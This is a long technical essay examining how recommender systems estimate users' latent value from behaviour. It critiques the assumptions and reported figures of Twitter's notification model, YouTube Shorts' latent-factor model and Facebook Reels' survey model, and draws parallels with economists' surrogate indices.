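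The absence of impossible estimates proves much less. Suppose 30% of a population tests positive for a disease. The true rate could be 0% if the test gives false positives for 30% of healthy people, or 100% if it detects only 30% of cases. Likewise, the full model's positive estimates could be badly wrong without any sign of it in the table.

### Where the 0.652 comes from

Milli and colleagues investigated why a model treated clicking as evidence against value. They found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, although they could press it without doing either. They reasoned that people probably needed to see more of the tweet before they could judge it. Because the model had no arrow from clicking to the anchor (pressing "See less often"), it could account for the extra presses only by inferring that users valued clicked notifications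 less.

The new arrows let the anchor have one rate after a click and another after an open, so the extra presses no longer count against clicking. This is a sensible correction, and Milli and colleagues expect it to matter for other recommenders too, since their users may also have to engage with an item before they can give feedback on it.

But the anchor provides no evidence about its own parents, so the correction also removes its evidence about clicks. The estimate after a click now depends on comparing random notifications with algorithmically chosen ones. For this comparison, Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones.

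If users valued none of the random notifications, then the click rate on those is simply the click rate on unvalued notifications. Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5 gives

$$P(V=1 \mid \text{click}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{click} \mid V=0)\,P(V=0)}{P(\text{click})} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{random}}(\text{click})}{2\,P(\text{click})}.$$

This formula, too, follows from the paper's equations and stated assumptions, though it does not appear in the paper. The reported estimate of 0.652 means that people clicked on the notifications in the fitted data about 1.44 times as often as on random ones, because $1/(2 \times 0.348) \approx 1.44$. For opens, the estimate of 0.685 gives a ratio of about 1.59. Neither figure depends on how often anyone pressed "See less often".

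The lower estimate, 0.316, came from the anchor, and the higher one, 0.652, came from the old algorithm's success at eliciting clicks, so the rise was more than a refinement of one measurement. The higher estimate would exceed 0.5 as long as the algorithm drew more clicks than chance. If Twitter had deployed an algorithm that drew three times as many clicks by writing vaguer, more tantalising notifications, the estimate after a click would have risen to 0.83.

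Milli and colleagues warn of this danger for an algorithm optimised for clicks. They don't state what Twitter's algorithm optimised at the time, but code that the company published after the study suggests that the warning may apply to it. According to that repository, *the algorithm*, Twitter's main notification ranker predicts the probabilities that users will open a notification and engage with it. If the earlier system was optimised for something similar, the value estimate for an open partly measured how well the system met its own objective.

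The two sets of notifications may also have gone to different people. X's help page *Notifications Recommendations* says that the company may use people's recent engagement to decide when to send them fewer notifications. If Twitter did this during the study, the notifications it chose went disproportionately to people who click a lot, and would have received more clicks than the random ones even if their content had been no better.

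Assuming that users value none of the random notifications is also rather pessimistic, since some users must have been glad to receive them. Assuming that users value 10% of them would raise the estimate after a click from 0.65 to 0.69. Accounting for clicks that the algorithm attracts without providing value could lower the estimate by far more.

### What the anchor contributes

The anchor does affect the estimates for behaviours that come after a click. In the full model, the probability that a user did not value a tweet they clicked on and favourited is

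$$P(V=0 \mid \text{click, favourite}) = P(V=0 \mid \text{click}) \times \frac{P(A=1 \mid \text{click, favourite})}{P(A=1 \mid \text{click})}.$$

The first factor is 0.348, from the comparison with random notifications. The second is the anchor's rate among people who clicked and favourited, divided by its rate among everyone who clicked. For example, if people who favourite a tweet press "See less often" a fifth as often as all clickers, the probability of no value falls to 0.07 and the value estimate rises to 0.93.

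The anchor therefore determines how behaviours rank among people who clicked. The old algorithm's record sets the starting point for all these behaviours and also influences how behaviours after a click compare with those after an open.

One result from Milli and colleagues shows what the model can add to a list of weights. A long session in the app gives an estimate of 0.906 if the user opened the notification from the home screen, but 0.641 if they clicked on it in the tab. Their explanation is that someone in the tab was already using the app, so the notification may have had little to do with how long they stayed. The formula above implies that people who stayed a long time after clicking pressed "See less often" about 3% more often than clickers in general, while people who stayed a long time after opening pressed it roughly 70% less often than openers in general.

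This pattern is some evidence for the model, because the difference came from the logs and has a sensible explanation. But irritation with notifications could also produce part of the pattern, since people who open alerts from the home screen and then stay may simply like alerts.

### A test that the random notifications allow

The paper's assumptions also imply a prediction that Milli and colleagues do not mention. If users valued none of the random notifications, and responded to unvalued notifications the same way in both sets, the formula for clicks must also hold for every other behaviour. Each estimate then implies how much more common that behaviour should be in the fitted data than on random notifications.

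| Behaviour | Value estimate, full model | Implied frequency relative to random notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.652 | 1.44 times |
| Open | 0.685 | 1.59 times |
| Watched the video | 0.772 | 2.2 times |
| Reply | 0.932 | 7.4 times |
| Favourite | 0.949 | 9.8 times |
| Retweet | 0.956 | 11 times |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.991 | 56 times |
| Quote tweet | 1.0 | Never happens on random notifications |

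The estimates for clicks and opens came from the ratios. The other estimates also used the anchor, so their ratios are predictions that could turn out false.

The prediction for lingering is hard to believe. People can linger on a tweet only after clicking or opening, and they did those things about one and a half times as often with the algorithm's notifications as with random ones. For the prediction to be right, someone who had reached the tweet would also have to be at least 35 times as likely to stay for more than 20 seconds if the algorithm had chosen it. Surely some people who tap on a random notification read the tweet, look at the replies and stay for half a minute.

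If the true ratio is much smaller, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Users may have valued some of the random notifications, or they may rarely both linger and press "See less often" for reasons that have little to do with value, for example because people who press the button tend to be in a hurry. Twitter could have checked the ratio using only the two sets of logs that Milli and colleagues already used.

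### The perfect score for quote tweets

A quote tweet, which is a retweet with the user's own comment added, scores 1.0 in all three models. In the naive Bayes formula, an estimate of 1 implies a lift of zero, so apparently nobody in the three days of data both quoted a tweet and pressed "See less often" on its notification. The full model also gives 1.0 because, if the two never occur together, the data contain no evidence of quote tweets among unvalued notifications.

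This is weak support for certainty. People quote tweets to recommend them, but also to mock or rebut them. Someone who has just written a scornful comment has no particular reason to go back to the notifications tab and press a button.

Both behaviours are also rare, so the lack of overlap could be chance. Suppose people press "See less often" on one notification in a thousand and the data contain 3,000 quote tweets. If quoting had no connection with value, the correct estimate would be 0.5 rather than 1, but we would expect only three overlaps and would see none about 5% of the time. With 30,000 quote tweets, chance would not be a credible explanation, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

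The fitted network assigns zero probability to a quote tweet on an unvalued notification, so once someone quotes the tweet, the value estimate is exactly 1 and no sign of displeasure can lower it. The network also assigns zero probability to "See less often" on a valued notification. If a user does both, the model gives that combination a probability of zero and can't compute a value estimate. A designer could avoid this by adding a small amount to each count before fitting, so that rare combinations become unlikely instead of impossible.

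### Does the pattern of estimates support the model?

Milli and colleagues checked whether the model's estimates had the pattern they expected. This is one of the five kinds of validity evidence they take from a standard handbook on testing. They expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and some behaviours, such as favourites, to be stronger evidence than others, such as clicks. The full model met both expectations.

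For clicks and opens, the first expectation was certain to hold, because the algorithm was better than chance at eliciting both. The check is more informative for the other behaviours, but it isn't independent of the model. Milli and colleagues added the arrows from click and open after the second network gave results they considered unreasonable. They had good reason to, since users did press the button more often after clicking. But the expectations had already helped to select the final model, so its agreement with them is not very surprising.

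The ordering of the explicit responses is better evidence. In all three networks, scores rise from replies to favourites to retweets to quote tweets, so this order does not depend on the disputed arrows. It reflects how often people combined each response with "See less often". The order would still be misleading if people who reply in anger don't bother to press that button.

Lingering does much worse by the same standard. In the second network, staying for more than 20 seconds is weaker evidence of value than a click, but in the full model it is stronger evidence than a retweet. Someone who thinks people often stare at things they dislike could reasonably prefer a different graph. The expectations come from the designers' views about what each behaviour means, and the designers would use the same views to set the weights in a weighted sum.

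Halpern and colleagues could test their medical model more directly because hospital billing codes approximately recorded each patient's conditions. They hid one of a patient's conditions and tested whether the model could identify it. Their final model was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained as if the anchors were always correct and 71% for one trained on the billing codes.

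The billing codes also revealed a failure that Halpern and colleagues would otherwise have missed. An earlier version of their model became better at predicting the observations in patients' records but worse at identifying the patients' conditions, because the hidden variables had drifted away from the conditions they were supposed to represent. The researchers fixed this by adding a term that tied each variable more closely to its anchor. Milli and colleagues fit their model by a different method, so the same drift may not occur. But they had nothing comparable to the billing codes, such as users' own reports of which notifications they valued, so they could not have detected a similar failure.

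They also chose not to report engagement figures, arguing that if value differs from engagement, a rise or fall in engagement would not show whether the estimate measures value. That is fair, but the paper reports no other outcome, and no experiment in which Twitter used the estimate to rank notifications or decide which ones to send.

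## How does a value estimate become a ranking score?

Milli and colleagues describe their value estimate as a "drop-in replacement" for objectives that score items by engagement. That is true for items people have already seen, since the company can look up what each person did and read off the probability. But a recommender has to choose items before anyone reacts to them. When Twitter decided whether to send a notification, it could know the user's history, the tweet and the time of day, but not whether the user would reply.

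Let $x$ be all the information the recommender has in advance about the user, the item and the moment. Let $g(b) = P(V=1 \mid b)$ be the value estimate after observing a full combination of behaviours $b$. The ranking score must depend on $x$ alone, and ideally it would be $P(V=1 \mid x)$. Milli and colleagues don't explain how to get from $g(b)$ to this score, but there are two natural ways.

### Two ways to score an item in advance

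One way is to predict the behaviours and average the value estimate over them:

1. Fit the latent-value model to the logs and calculate $g(b)$ for every combination of behaviours.
2. Train a second model to predict how likely each combination is, given $x$. Each training example pairs the features of an item someone saw with everything that person did.
3. For each candidate item, multiply the predicted probability of each combination by its value estimate, and add up the results:

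$$s(x) = \sum_b P(b \mid x)\, g(b).$$

In the earlier example where users reply to 4% of valued items and 1% of unvalued ones, the value estimate is 0.8 after a reply and about 0.49 without one. An item with a 10% chance of a reply therefore scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.49, or about 0.52.

The second model has to predict combinations of behaviours, whereas a ranker like X's predicts each behaviour separately. If an item has a 5% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, the same people might do both or different people might do one each, and the value estimate can differ between these cases. Because there are many combinations, the model can predict behaviours in sequence, starting with the click and then predicting a reply given a click.

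The other way is to predict the value estimate directly:

1. Fit the latent-value model as before.
2. For every item in the logs, calculate $g(b)$ from what the user did and attach it as a label.
3. Train a model to predict this label from $x$, with a penalty equal to the squared error.

The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label among cases with the same $x$. That average is $\sum_b P(b \mid x)\,g(b)$, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, both methods give the same score. The direct method takes less compute to run because it produces one number per item, but engineers have to relabel the logs and retrain the ranker whenever they revise the latent-value model. With the first method, they only have to replace the table of value estimates, and they can see which predicted behaviours gave an item its high score.

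### Does a reply mean the same thing everywhere?

Both methods rely on the same assumption. The exact probability that a user will value an item is

$$P(V=1 \mid x) = \sum_b P(b \mid x)\, P(V=1 \mid b, x).$$

The score $s(x)$ uses $P(V=1 \mid b)$ where this formula has $P(V=1 \mid b, x)$. The two are equal if $x$ provides no further information about value once the behaviours are known. Otherwise, the score is wrong unless the errors for different combinations of behaviours happen to cancel.

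A reply must therefore be equally good evidence of value whether the user likes to thank people or to argue, and whether the reply is to a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's insult. X instead treats replies to friends as stronger evidence by giving them extra weight.

The same applies when a user doesn't respond, which matters more because most items get no response. An alert with the final score gives a football fan everything she wanted, so she has no reason to open it. If she ignores an alert that says "You won't believe who scored", she probably didn't care, but the value estimate counts both non-responses the same way.

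The ranking score assumes that the probability of value given behaviour is constant. This also conflicts with the assumption that let Milli and colleagues compare random and chosen notifications, which is that the rates of behaviour given value are constant. By Bayes' rule, if those rates stay the same and the share of valued items changes, the probability that a clicked item is valued changes too. If users valued none of the random notifications, that probability would be 0 for a random notification, but it is 0.652 in the fitted data.

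This conflict turns out to be less harmful to a ranking than one might expect. Suppose behaviours depend on $x$ only through value, and write $\pi(x)$ for the true probability $P(V=1 \mid x)$. Then

$$s(x) = m_0 + \pi(x)\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_1$ is the average value estimate among valued items and $m_0$ the average among unvalued ones. As long as behaviours carry some information about value, $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, so the score puts items in the right order.

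The scores themselves can be badly wrong. If replies are the only behaviour and the rates are 4% and 1%, an item the user is certain to value scores 0.505, and one the user is certain not to value scores 0.495. An app that sent only notifications scoring above 0.6 would never send any.

If behaviours depended on $x$ only through value, and people clicked more on what they valued, the predicted probability of a click would rise with $\pi(x)$, so ranking by predicted clicks would give the same order as ranking by estimated value. The argument for estimating latent value is that some posts attract clicks or replies for reasons other than value. A value estimate can improve on predicted clicks only where that happens, and it is reliable there only to the extent that each combination of behaviours means the same thing from one post to the next.

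A designer could relax the assumption by fitting the latent-value model separately for different kinds of users and posts, but this is hard because the anchor is rare. In the earlier example, it took about 16,000 replies to measure one anchor rate accurately, so measuring it for a hundred groups would take about 1.6 million. The assumptions about the anchor would also have to hold within every group.

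### The same problem in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know a programme's long-term effect without waiting years. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. They learn the prediction from people whose long-term outcomes are already known, then compare the average prediction for participants and non-participants.

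One test of this used a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised participants' average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first six quarters, built with data from three other places in California, estimated the effect at 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstated the nine-year effect because the benefit faded. An index based on only the first quarter gave 1.1 points, so the estimate depends heavily on which short-term outcomes the index includes.

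In a recommender, behaviours play the role of the short-term outcomes, or surrogates, and value plays the role of the long-term outcome. The treatment is the choice of item. Athey and colleagues call their central assumption surrogacy:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

The surrogate index requires the outcome $Y$ to be independent of the treatment $W$, given the surrogates $S$ and the person's earlier characteristics $X$. The ranking score needs nearly the same condition. Because the surrogate index includes $X$, a reply may mean different things for people with different characteristics. The value estimate of Milli and colleagues includes only behaviours, so it requires a reply to mean the same thing for all users and all items.

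The second assumption, comparability, is that the relation between surrogates and outcome is the same in the old data as in the new. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If a company has mostly run informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy, and clicks look like a good surrogate for purchases. If the company then runs a clickbait advert, clicks rise but interest in the product doesn't, so an estimate based on the old data would overstate purchases. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would probably reduce this error, since people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

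Recording more behaviours should help a recommender for the same reason, but it may not be enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates. Suppose people with a free evening click on more posts and also enjoy more of what they read. Anyone might click on a tempting headline, but a click on a dull one suggests the person has time to spare. The click on the dull headline therefore predicts more value, even though both headlines affect value only by getting the click. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

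A recommender company is also less able to check its estimates than the economists were. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications when the treatment and the long-term outcome appear in separate datasets. But they could check the Riverside estimate because employment records for the full nine years already existed. If value means endorsement on reflection, the company will never have such a record to check its estimate against.

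The economists also need only an average effect, so errors for different people can cancel out, whereas a ranker compares particular items for a particular person. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to ranking because it uses a surrogate index to decide which customers should get a discount. This requires assuming that discounts affect long-term retention and revenue through things the company soon observes, such as how much people read or watch.

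If a company defines value as something it can eventually record, such as whether users stay for a year, it can also use the method in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026). This method relaxes both assumptions by relating average short-term results to average long-term results across experiments. It needs at least as many past experiments as short-term outcomes, and usually many more.

### When is a weighted sum just as good?

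The averaged value estimate is sometimes a weighted sum in disguise. If each behaviour changes the value estimate by a fixed amount $w_k$, whatever else the user does, then $g(b) = c + \sum_k w_k b_k$, and averaging gives

$$s(x) = c + \sum_k w_k\, P(B_k = 1 \mid x).$$

Apart from the constant, this is the formula that X uses. It is exact if the company records only one behaviour or if users never do more than one thing with an item, and it is a good approximation if they rarely do. Even then, the latent-value model is useful for choosing the weights, because $w_k$ is the difference between the value estimate after behaviour $k$ alone and the estimate after no response. Athey and colleagues do something similar in the linear version of their index, where regression coefficients replace subjective judgements about how much each short-term outcome matters.

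On most platforms, combinations of actions are common because people have to click before they can reply. In the Twitter model, a long session raises the estimate from 0.685 to 0.906 after an open, but lowers it slightly, from 0.652 to 0.641, after a click. A weighted sum with one weight for long sessions adds the same amount in both cases.

Engineers could fix this by adding a term for "opened from the home screen and stayed a long time". With enough such terms, a weighted sum can reproduce any value estimate. The latent-value model finds these terms from the logs, but it can find the wrong ones if its graph or anchor is wrong.

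### Why not average the estimates for single behaviours?

Milli and colleagues mostly publish estimates for single behaviours, such as 0.932 after a reply. Averaging these to build a score ignores how the behaviours combine. In the first of the three models fitted to the same logs, the estimate is 0.83 after a like and 0.80 after a reply, which average to 0.82. But the two behaviours are independent pieces of evidence in that model, so the estimated probability that someone who does both values the item is 0.95.

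Averaging also goes wrong when one behaviour requires another. Twitter users can reply only after clicking or opening, so the estimate of 0.932 for a reply already reflects that step. Averaging it with the 0.652 for a click gives 0.79, which lowers the estimate because of a step that every reply requires.

It is also a mistake to multiply each behaviour's predicted probability by the value estimate for that behaviour alone and add up the products, because this rewards behaviours that are evidence against value. Suppose replies are mostly quarrels, and the value estimate is 0.2 after a reply and higher without one. Each extra percentage point in the predicted chance of a reply still adds 0.002 to the sum. The correct score averages the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so a greater chance of a reply lowers it.

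### Does the prior only rescale the score?

For their Twitter model, Milli and colleagues are right that the prior only rescales the estimates. If $p$ is the prior, their equations can be rearranged to give

$$P(V=0 \mid b) = (1-p)\,K(b),$$

where $K(b)$ depends on the logs but not on $p$. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies every probability that a user does not value an item by 0.4. Averaging over predicted behaviours preserves this, so the items stay in the same order.

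The result depends on the assumption that users valued none of the random notifications. If the designer guesses that they valued some, the estimated click rate on unvalued notifications changes with the prior, and the ranking of combinations of behaviours can change too.

If the designer already knows how often people respond in each way to valued and unvalued items, changing only the prior can also reorder posts, not just rescale their scores. Suppose post A always leads to a response that is 1.5 times as common for valued items as for unvalued ones. Post B leads half the time to a response that is nine times as common for valued items, and half the time to one that is a quarter as common. With a prior of 0.5, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55. With a prior of 0.2, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.38, so B moves ahead.

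Even pure rescaling can change the ranking once the system combines the score with other numbers. Suppose a feed used the Twitter estimates together with X's rule that posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score. Take a stranger's post that is certain to get a retweet and a friend's post that is certain to get only a click. With a prior of 0.5, the stranger's post ranks higher, at 0.72 to 0.65, but with a prior of 0.8 it ranks lower, at 0.74 to 0.86. The higher prior pushes both estimates towards 1, which shrinks the gap between them enough for the penalty to outweigh it.

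### Where the score enters the system

Large recommenders choose items in stages, and a company can use a value score at any of them. In the first stage, candidate retrieval, X gathers posts from accounts the viewer follows and searches the rest of the platform for others. Many retrieval systems, like the idealised recommender of Boutilier and colleagues, represent users and items as points in a shared space and match those with the greatest affinity. A company could train these points to predict the value estimate instead of a click. If it trains retrieval on clicks, a value score used later can't bring back the posts that retrieval missed.

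The next place is pre-scoring, where a fairly lightweight model scores the candidates before the final ranking. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube Shorts uses latent value at this stage. One network infers latent value from what YouTube knows before showing a video, and uses behaviours only as training targets. The score is a main input to the ranking formula. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) also argues for predicting value early, noting that many existing methods predict long-term value only at the re-ranking stage, when far fewer candidates remain.

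The last place to use a value estimate is the final formula. The version of X's formula described by codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* combines 18 predicted probabilities and one other metric. A value score could replace the whole sum or become one more term. Adding a term is easier to test, but it counts likes and replies twice, once through their own weights and once through the value estimate.

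Companies can also train a value score on survey answers, without needing an anchor. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) uses a survey-based model to adjust scores in the final stage of a social media platform's ranking. For Facebook Reels, Meta (2026) predicts survey answers with a model whose inputs include the system's existing predictions of user behaviour. If it also receives other features of the user and video, such a model can learn that a likely reply is a good sign for one video and a bad sign for another, which a fixed $g(b)$ cannot do.

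## What do YouTube Shorts and Facebook Reels use as evidence of value?

Most viewers of short videos swipe to the next one without pressing anything, so the company often learns only how long they watched. Google and Meta have each published a way to estimate value under these conditions. For YouTube Shorts, Google infers a few hidden factors from many behaviours at once. For Facebook Reels, Meta asks a small sample of viewers about a video they just saw and trains a model to predict the answers.

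### How the YouTube Shorts model works

Watch time is hard to interpret because it depends on the length of the video. Twelve seconds is most of a 15-second clip but only a fifth of a one-minute clip. Dividing by the length shifts the bias from long videos to short ones, which are easier to finish. Likes are clearer evidence, but some people like nearly everything they see and others never like anything.

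Chang and colleagues respond with a factorised latent value model, which predicts each behaviour in two parts. The first is a baseline that uses only the video's duration, the user's propensity (roughly, how readily that person responds to videos in general) and the session's context, so it has no information about whether this video suits this user.

The second part sees everything YouTube knows before it shows the video and condenses it into three numbers, called latent factors:

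- $z_p$, consumption, which reflects how much of the video the user is likely to watch.
- $z_a$, active response, which reflects how likely the user is to press something.
- $z_s$, valence, which reflects whether the reaction is likely to be positive or negative.

Suppose three people watch a long video to the end. The first scrolls on, the second likes it and the third presses dislike. Their consumption is the same, but only the second and third give an active response, and their responses have opposite valence.

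For a yes-or-no signal $k$, such as a like, the model adds the two parts on the scale of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_k=1)}{P(y_k=0)} = b_k(x_b) + \gamma_k\,h_k(m_k \odot z).$$

Here $b_k(x_b)$ is the baseline's prediction from its three inputs, and $z$ contains the three factors. The mask $m_k$ is a fixed list of zeros and ones that selects the factors used to predict signal $k$. This routing uses consumption to explain watch time and completion, and active response and valence together to explain explicit feedback such as likes, dislikes and survey answers. The function $h_k$ turns the selected factors into a prediction, and $\gamma_k$ is a learned positive multiplier.

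Without a constraint, a neural network could split the prediction between the baseline and the latent part in any proportion. For example, the baseline could predict nothing and the latent part could carry all the information about duration. Chang and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the baseline's output as a fixed number when it adjusts the latent part. The baseline is trained separately to predict every signal as well as it can from its three inputs. The latent part can then improve the prediction only by accounting for what the baseline missed.

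Training minimises a sum of three losses,

$$J = J_{\text{combined}} + J_{\text{baseline}} + \beta J_{\text{factors}},$$

where the number $\beta$ sets how much the last term counts. The combined loss penalises errors that the two parts make together, with a separate weight for each signal. It skips missing signals, so a survey that nobody answered does not count as a bad review. The baseline loss penalises the baseline's own errors in the same way. The last term keeps the factors close to a standard bell curve centred on zero, which discourages the network from using them as arbitrary codes.

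YouTube ranks videos by combining $\sigma(z_s)$, which maps valence to a value between 0 and 1, with $\text{softplus}(z_p) = \ln(1+e^{z_p})$, which makes consumption positive. The score leaves out active response because a viewer's tendency to press buttons is not evidence of preference unless we know which buttons they press.

Chang and colleagues do not say how they combine the two numbers, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one video has high consumption and poor valence ($z_p = 1$, $z_s = -1$), and another has average consumption and fairly good valence ($z_p = 0$, $z_s = 0.5$). The first video ranks higher if the system adds the two numbers (1.58 versus 1.32), but the second ranks higher if it multiplies them (0.43 versus 0.35).

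### Is duration really contamination?

The baseline makes most sense where a feature affects behaviour without affecting value. Suppose a user finishes 60% of 15-second videos and 20% of one-minute videos. The system is choosing between a short video she has a 65% chance of finishing and a long one she has a 35% chance of finishing. Ranking by completion would favour the short video, but on the log-odds scale it exceeds its baseline by only 0.21, while the long one exceeds its baseline by 0.77. If long videos are simply harder to finish, the long one is the better match.

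But perhaps she finishes fewer long videos because many of them drag. In that case, the long video is only better than most other long videos, and the correction has ranked it above a short video she would have preferred. The logs are consistent with both explanations. The baseline removes everything that duration can predict, including any part of value that varies with duration.

Propensity raises the same question, since a user who likes many videos may press the like button readily or may enjoy Shorts more than other people do. The answer matters less for ranking, because YouTube chooses among videos for one person at one moment, and that person's general propensity to respond is the same for every video. Removing propensity mainly stops the model from learning during training to overrate videos because enthusiastic users watch them.

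Chang and colleagues show that the baseline's predicted watch time rises with duration while the consumption part of the ranking score stays roughly flat. This confirms that the correction works as they intended, but it doesn't show that long and short videos are equally valuable on average. Survey answers broken down by duration would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report them, even though the model trains on survey-style feedback.

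### What the routing can and cannot identify

Without routing, the three factors would have no fixed meaning. The network could replace consumption and valence with their sum and difference, adjust the functions that use them, and still make the same predictions. Chang and colleagues cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can recover separate, meaningful factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions.

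The masks are one such assumption. If valence cannot influence the prediction of watch time, a factor that mixes valence with watch time will predict worse than one that keeps them separate. The labels guard against label swapping, because satisfied survey answers and dislikes show which end of the valence scale is good.

The separation between active response and valence is harder to assess because Chang and colleagues do not publish the masks. They write that each factor influences a distinct set of signals, but if every explicit signal can use both factors, the masks do not separate the two. They also don't specify the form of $h_k$, and the positive multiplier fixes a factor's direction only if $h_k$ cannot reverse it.

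They offer some evidence that the factors are stable. In three models trained from scratch, liked videos and videos with explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence, always in the same direction. But the models learned valence partly from these signals, so some separation was to be expected.

A stable factor can still measure something other than what it is taken to measure. The consumption factor captures whatever makes people watch for longer than the baseline predicts. They may do so because they enjoy a video, or because it promises a surprise and delays it until the last second. The Twitter model could produce impossible probabilities when its assumptions conflicted with the logs, which would reveal the problem, but this network lacks that check because it will find three factors in almost any logs.

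### What the YouTube tests found

Chang and colleagues compared their model with the system YouTube had been using. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases where a behaviour occurred above those where it did not. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores about the share of cases where the behaviour occurred, so scores for rare signals such as dislikes are low.

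| Signal | Previous system | New model, full | New model, baseline only | New model, latent part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.6898 | 0.6722 | 0.3065 | 0.6617 |
| Like | 0.2522 | 0.3190 | 0.1860 | 0.0715 |
| Dislike | 0.0038 | 0.0054 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

The new model predicts likes and dislikes better but completion slightly worse. It also reduces the typical error in predicted watch time by about 5%.

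Chang and colleagues argue that completion accuracy fell because the new model measures preference better. They say the old system's score was inflated because it relied on people's tendency to finish short videos more often. The new model did better on videos longer than a minute, by 0.0032 on average, and worse on shorter ones, by 0.0053.

This explanation is not fully convincing. The 0.6722 comes from the full model, which includes the baseline and so can also use duration. And a model that predicts completion better for long videos is still predicting a behaviour rather than a preference.

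The improvement for likes also needs careful reading, because YouTube does not rank by the full prediction. The ranking score leaves out the baseline, and the latent part alone scores only 0.0715 on likes, far below the old system. That low score is less of a problem than it seems, because predicting likes across all users depends heavily on knowing which users tend to like videos, and this doesn't help choose between videos for one person. A better test would measure how well the ranking score orders videos for the same user, but the paper doesn't report one.

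In a 14-day online experiment, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues do not define this metric, which could be an average survey answer, a count of likes or a mixture of several behaviours. If it includes signals that the model learned to predict, the gain partly shows that the model met its training target. They also report no margin of error and do not name the "guardrail" metrics, which they say did not change.

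The experiment compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the baseline, the routing or a better network. New videos also did more than 2% better at attracting early engagement and reaching a wide audience, which is useful to creators but is another engagement result.

### How Facebook Reels uses a survey

Meta described its User True Interest Survey model in January 2026, following a 2025 conference paper by Lv, Hogg and colleagues. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. This produces thousands of answers a day, which is very few for a platform of that size.

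Meta trains a small model on top of its main ranking model to estimate the probability that a user would give a favourable survey answer. The small model's inputs are the main model's predictions and features of the user and the video. Because the main model has already learned from abundant behavioural data, the small one only has to learn how those predictions relate to survey answers. In effect, the survey answers help determine how much weight a predicted like or share gets, which engineers would otherwise set by hand.

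The final ranking formula includes the resulting score, giving videos with high scores a modest boost and demoting those with low scores. Meta also uses the model earlier in the process, to update its profiles of users' interests and to train the systems that retrieve candidate videos.

Meta compared the model with its previous rules of thumb for identifying videos that match a user's interests.

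| Measure | Previous rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all judgements that are correct) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that are real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures reveal something Meta does not state. If $p$ is the share of surveyed videos that count as a match and $r$ is the recall, then

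$$1 - \text{accuracy} = p\left(1 - 2r + \frac{r}{\text{precision}}\right).$$

Both columns give a value of about 39% for $p$. A system that always predicted "no match" would therefore be right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is substantially better, but according to viewers, more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

Other companies have found survey answers hard to predict too. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. A linear prediction with that correlation explains only 4% of the variation in the answers. Several platforms also found that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

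### Who answers the survey?

Few people respond to these surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

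People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) examined a large recommender at Google in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. Users answered roughly 2% of surveys, and the response rate was higher where satisfaction was higher, so a model trained on the raw answers would learn mainly from satisfied users.

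They corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting. A second model predicts how likely each person is to answer, and each answer then counts in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{answer} \mid x)},$$

where $x$ contains what the company knows about the user, the item and the context. If football fans answer 4% of surveys and gardeners 1%, each gardener's answer counts four times as much, and the two groups regain their proper shares.

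This works only if, among people with the same $x$, those who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. Suppose half of the viewers in a group enjoyed a video. The viewers who enjoyed it answer 3% of surveys, and the others answer 1%. Measured satisfaction will then be 75% instead of 50%. The group's overall response rate is 2%, so every answer gets the same weight of 50, and the corrected figure is still 75%.

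This problem may affect the estimates of Christakopoulou and colleagues, who suggest that people tend to answer only when they feel strongly about an item. Their causal diagram includes a hidden factor that influences both whether people answer and what they say. They also cap the weights to keep the estimates stable, so the people least likely to answer receive less than the full correction.

In tests, the weighting reduced prediction errors for people who were unlikely to respond. But those errors could be measured only for the people who did respond, since nobody knows what the others would have said. In a live experiment, which provides somewhat better evidence, dissatisfying experiences fell overall, most clearly among users with the lowest response rates, but rose slightly among those who answered most often.

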